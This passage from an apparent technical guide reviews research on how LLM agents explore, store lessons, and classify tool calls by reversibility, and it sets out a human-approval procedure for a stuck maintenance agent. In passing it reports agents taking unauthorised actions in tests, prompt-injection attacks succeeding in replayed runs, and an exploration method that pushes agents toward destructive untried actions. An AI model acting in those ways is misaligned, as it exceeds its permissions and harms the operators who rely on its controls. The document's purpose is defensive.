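| DORA Explorer | 70% | 45 |

A high temperature helped with the buttons, where changing a word can change the action, but in the text games it mostly produced invalid or incoherent commands.

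### Attempts, plans and instructions

Engineers can also let the agent make more attempts, but that helps only if the attempts differ. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed number of queries among several separate runs and kept the best result. They prove that splitting the queries can't beat the best possible single run on their tasks, but it still improved the models' results. A likely reason is that each new run starts without the previous run's early choices. Periodically replacing the history with a summary also helped.

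Varying the plan is more direct. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a training method in which the model writes a strategy before each step, and the strategies vary. The method did better than earlier ones in coding and tool use, but writing the strategies slows the agent down. *STARK* (2025) uses a high temperature for the agent that plans and a low one for the agent that writes code. That division would suit the retraining job, because the engineers want new ideas from the planner and correctly spelled folder names in the code.

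DORA Explorer varies whole actions. At each step:

1. The model decides whether to explore. If not, it takes its most probable action.
2. If it explores, it writes a list of 20 candidate actions in one go, which gives more variety than asking for one action 20 times.
3. The program removes actions the agent has already tried in the same situation.
4. It scores the rest by how probable the model finds their wording, with a penalty if some tokens are much less probable than others.
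5. It picks action a with probability proportional to exp(λ × score of a).

The parameter λ controls exploration explicitly. It is an inverse temperature, but it applies to complete actions. A designer can raise it on a schedule to reduce exploration over time, as with a decaying ε, or let the model choose it at each step. The list alone was not enough, since picking from it at random did worse than not exploring.

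Telling the agent to explore did little to help. In TextWorld, a prompt that encouraged exploration lowered the score for three of the four models. Gurjar and colleagues also counted loops, in which the agent repeated an action in the same situation, and how often it escaped them by reaching a new situation within three steps. Llama 3.1 8B escaped 3 of 612 loops with an ordinary prompt, 5 of 663 with the exploration prompt, and 36 of 185 with DORA Explorer.

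DORA Explorer needs the model's token probabilities, which most commercial models don't provide, and its scores don't account for harm. Removing actions the agent has already tried also pushes it towards untried ones. If two of the 20 candidates are destructive and the agent works through the list in random order, it has a 76% chance of trying at least one destructive action in its first ten attempts.

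### How well current agents explore

Larger models also explore too little in some tests. In one of JafariRaviz and colleagues' three tasks, a model can query 36 or 48 points to find the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. A simple program that uses 80% of its queries across the whole range and the rest near the best point found so far almost always finds the tall peak. The models often settled on an early peak and queried the points around it. Across the three tasks, GPT-5 earned between 62% and 93% as much as the simple programs. GPT-5 mini did worse when it reasoned at length before answering.

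*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 15 models on 120 tasks with hidden rules. In one, pressing a switch may change several lights, and the agent must work out the connections. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded in 44% of tasks. That figure doesn't separate poor exploration from poor reasoning, so it is weaker evidence on exploration than the comparison with simple programs.

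In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), agents had to find the item a person was referring to in a conversation. Several stopped finding anything new after a few tool calls. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 used few calls and came across the right item in 72% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash searched more widely and was slightly more accurate overall.

Repetition may also survive further training. *Align While Search* (2025) describes an agent based on GPT-4o mini that searched for objects in households with different layouts. Only 21% of its action sequences were distinct, and the repetition persisted after training on expert demonstrations. But more searching isn't always better. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), researchers let agents explore for up to 100 steps, then gave the agents' findings to a second agent to use in a task. Poor exploration could make the second agent less successful.

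Most of these models are small or no longer the newest, and the tasks are artificial, so the studies support only the modest conclusion that engineers shouldn't assume a capable agent will change course on its own. Engineers should also distinguish useful failures from wasted ones. Under the labelling rules in *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), a reasonable first attempt that fails can count as exploratory if the failure is informative, but further attempts along the same ruled-out path count as noise. Of the three reruns of the retraining job, only the first was a useful test, because it checked whether the error was temporary.

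### Three places to keep what the agent learns

| Where the agent learns | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Within a task | The text the model can see | Until the task ends |
| External memory | Notes that later tasks can retrieve | Until someone or the memory system removes them |
| Weight updates | The model itself | Until a later update changes or reverses it |

If the agent finds out tonight why the retraining fails, it can use that knowledge tonight without any special method, but it will have to work out the reason again next month unless it has stored what it learned.

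*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested external memory with models whose weights stayed fixed. The agents answered simulated bank customers in 97 tasks, each run four times, and could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule for its memory. In one condition, it learned only whether it had succeeded, and after a failure it could record only what to avoid. In the other, it was also given the correct actions after each failure.

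| Model | No memory | Success or failure only | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 22 of these at least once when given corrections, but only 5 when given success-or-failure feedback. A note about what to avoid doesn't supply the right answer, so the agent still has to find it by exploring. Tablan and colleagues describe no setting that controls how much the agent explores.

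The memory can also discourage exploration. Under its instructions, the agent may not contradict a rule that a correction has verified, although it can record a conflict separately. If the bank changed its policy, an old rule could keep the agent from trying the new procedure, as an outdated estimate keeps the controller from retrying setting 2. The memory system removes old notes and reconciles conflicts, but the experiment included no policy change. The researchers ran each condition only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

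### Updating the weights

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, also train the lessons into the model. The model plays a game, writes down lessons from the transcripts, and then trains to act without the lessons as it would with them. The updated model then repeats the cycle. The games were Frozen Lake, where the player must avoid holes on a small grid, and Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target. The researchers withheld the rules, so the models had to discover them.

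In the game Frozen Lake, a model with 1.7 billion parameters succeeded in 7.3% of games at first, 23.8% when it could see its own lessons, and 31.1% after training on them. Lessons from a larger model raised its success rate only to 22.7%. Tablan and colleagues found the opposite with external memory, where Mistral Large did better with Claude Sonnet 5's notes (28.9%) than with its own. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree.

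Dong and colleagues kept the sampling temperature at 0.7 and had no other exploration control. That could matter because training on a mistaken lesson might make the model less likely to try the moves that would disprove it. For example, one of the Sokoban lessons they print is to move closer to the goal with every step, but the player often has to walk away from the goal to get behind the box.

*CLaaS* (continual learning as a service; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) updates a model while it is in use. The system stores conversations with their rewards, trains a small add-on to the model's weights in the background, and loads each new version into the running model. In the experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had to obey a set of rules while an attacking model, which adapted to its earlier results, tried up to three times to make it break them.

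Across 100 scenarios, the share in which the model followed its rules rose from 27.2% to 75.2% with the best training method. When the model was shown earlier feedback but not trained, the share was 24.1%. The 75.2% includes scenarios the model had trained on, however. On groups of scenarios it had not yet trained on, the average was 61.2%, more than twice the starting level.

CLaaS doesn't control exploration explicitly either. The temperature was again 0.7, and the model's answers became less varied during training with all three methods. The system also learns from one attempt per situation, because a deployed agent can't rewind a real conversation to compare several attempts. The test involved no tools, so a failed attempt broke a rule but changed nothing outside the conversation.

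Both studies used small models and narrow tasks. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on users' follow-up messages in about 14,000 real conversations, reasoning that a complaint or correction shows how the answer should have differed. Qwen3-8B improved modestly, for example from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. Older GPT models had written the answers in those conversations, so the model being trained did no exploring. Cursor, as described earlier, does train on its deployed model's own choices in live use.

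### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

In all this work, the agents explored in games, simulations or chats, but the maintenance agent can delete real records. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between returning the text in front of the model to an earlier point, which is always possible, and returning the outside world to an earlier state, which is possible only if the agent's actions can be undone.

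*Can You Undo It?* sorts tool calls into five classes, each with a suggested rule. The engineers can reduce them to three groups.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Group for the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act freely | Read-only |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then report | Undoable |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Undoable within the budget, otherwise permanent |
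| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Permanent |
| Irreversible | Impossible | Never act without approval | Permanent |

An action counts as restorable only if the full earlier state is recorded, the agent already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. *POLAR* (2026) instead treats reversibility as a matter of degree and works out a sequence of recovery steps before the action, so that a person can inspect the steps.

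The labels are uncertain. For *Can You Undo It?*, one of the researchers reviewed 148 draft labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. He agreed with 75 and put 67 in a more serious class. A call's class also depends on its details, since the same database tool can read a table or delete it. The engineers should therefore treat a call as permanent if they can't classify it.

Even reading a web page can be risky, because the agent sends a request to an outside server and the request can leak data. A replay of recorded test runs included 29 in which an attack had succeeded and the harmful action could be identified. A rule that paused the agent before every change would have caught 18 of these attacks. A stricter rule that also paused it before web requests made after it had read data would have caught all 29. In harmless runs, the stricter rule would have required approval about 1.6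 times per run. At five minutes per approval, a supervisor would spend about 13 hours on approvals for 100 tasks a day.

### A procedure for a stuck agent

1. **Stop the loop.** If the agent gets the same result from the same action twice, the program that runs it blocks a third attempt.
2. **Record what the failures ruled out.** The agent keeps this note even if it later restores the files.
3. **List and classify.** The agent writes a list of different next steps, and a fixed set of rules sorts them into the three groups.
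4. **Vary the read-only actions first.** The agent may choose freely among them, with a high temperature for plans and a low one for exact commands.
5. **Then vary the undoable ones.** Before each, the program saves the current state and checks that it can restore it. The agent gets five attempts.
6. **Ask before anything permanent.** The supervisor approves one exact command. If the agent changes a word, it has to ask again.
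7. **Hand over.** If nothing has worked, an engineer takes the task.

The program that runs the tools has to enforce these limits, because an instruction in the prompt can't stop the model from making a call. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions during tests.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a similar way for an agent to return to an earlier state. An agent that is stuck asks to go back and gives its reason, and a separate reviewer decides whether to allow it. The system refuses if the agent has done nothing since its last return, because going back again would change nothing.

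For the retraining job, the list might look like this:

| Next step | Group |
|---|---|
| Compare the error log with the last successful run | Read-only |
| Look at last night's records through an account that can't change them | Read-only |
| Install an older version of a software library in a separate test copy | Undoable |
| Convert the shared records to a new format | Permanent |
| Send the records to the software's supplier | Permanent |
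| Load a new policy into the controller | Permanent |

The agent compares the logs and sees that a library changed version the day before the first failure. It installs the older version in the test copy, and the retraining runs. It then asks an engineer to approve the same change in the working system. Neither of the two new actions it has tried could have harmed the server room. The new policy still has to pass its usual tests and obey the shield.

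### Where undo fails

Even if the agent saves a copy of the shared records before converting them, restoring that copy can delete records added since. Suppose it saves the copy and converts the records at 2 am, and at 5 am an engineer notices that the conversion has dropped the probability of each choice. The controller has added 18 records in those three hours, and restoring the whole copy would delete them.

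*Can You Undo It?* tested ways to undo an agent's changes after someone else had made later changes. Restoring the old file erased the other person's edit to a different paragraph in all four test files. A merge that removed only the agent's change kept that edit. When both had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. The database then matched its original state, so a check against that state would have reported success.

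A merge would save the 18 new records. But if the conversion also removed the probabilities from records the controller wrote after 2 am, no earlier copy contains those probabilities. The engineers would then have to leave those decisions out when they evaluate other policies.

If the agent had sent the records to the supplier, a backup would not help. The supplier might delete its copy on request, but the engineers couldn't make anyone who had read the records forget them. Restoring damaged records also wouldn't reverse what other people or machines had already done with them, such as running the server room on a policy trained on the damaged data.
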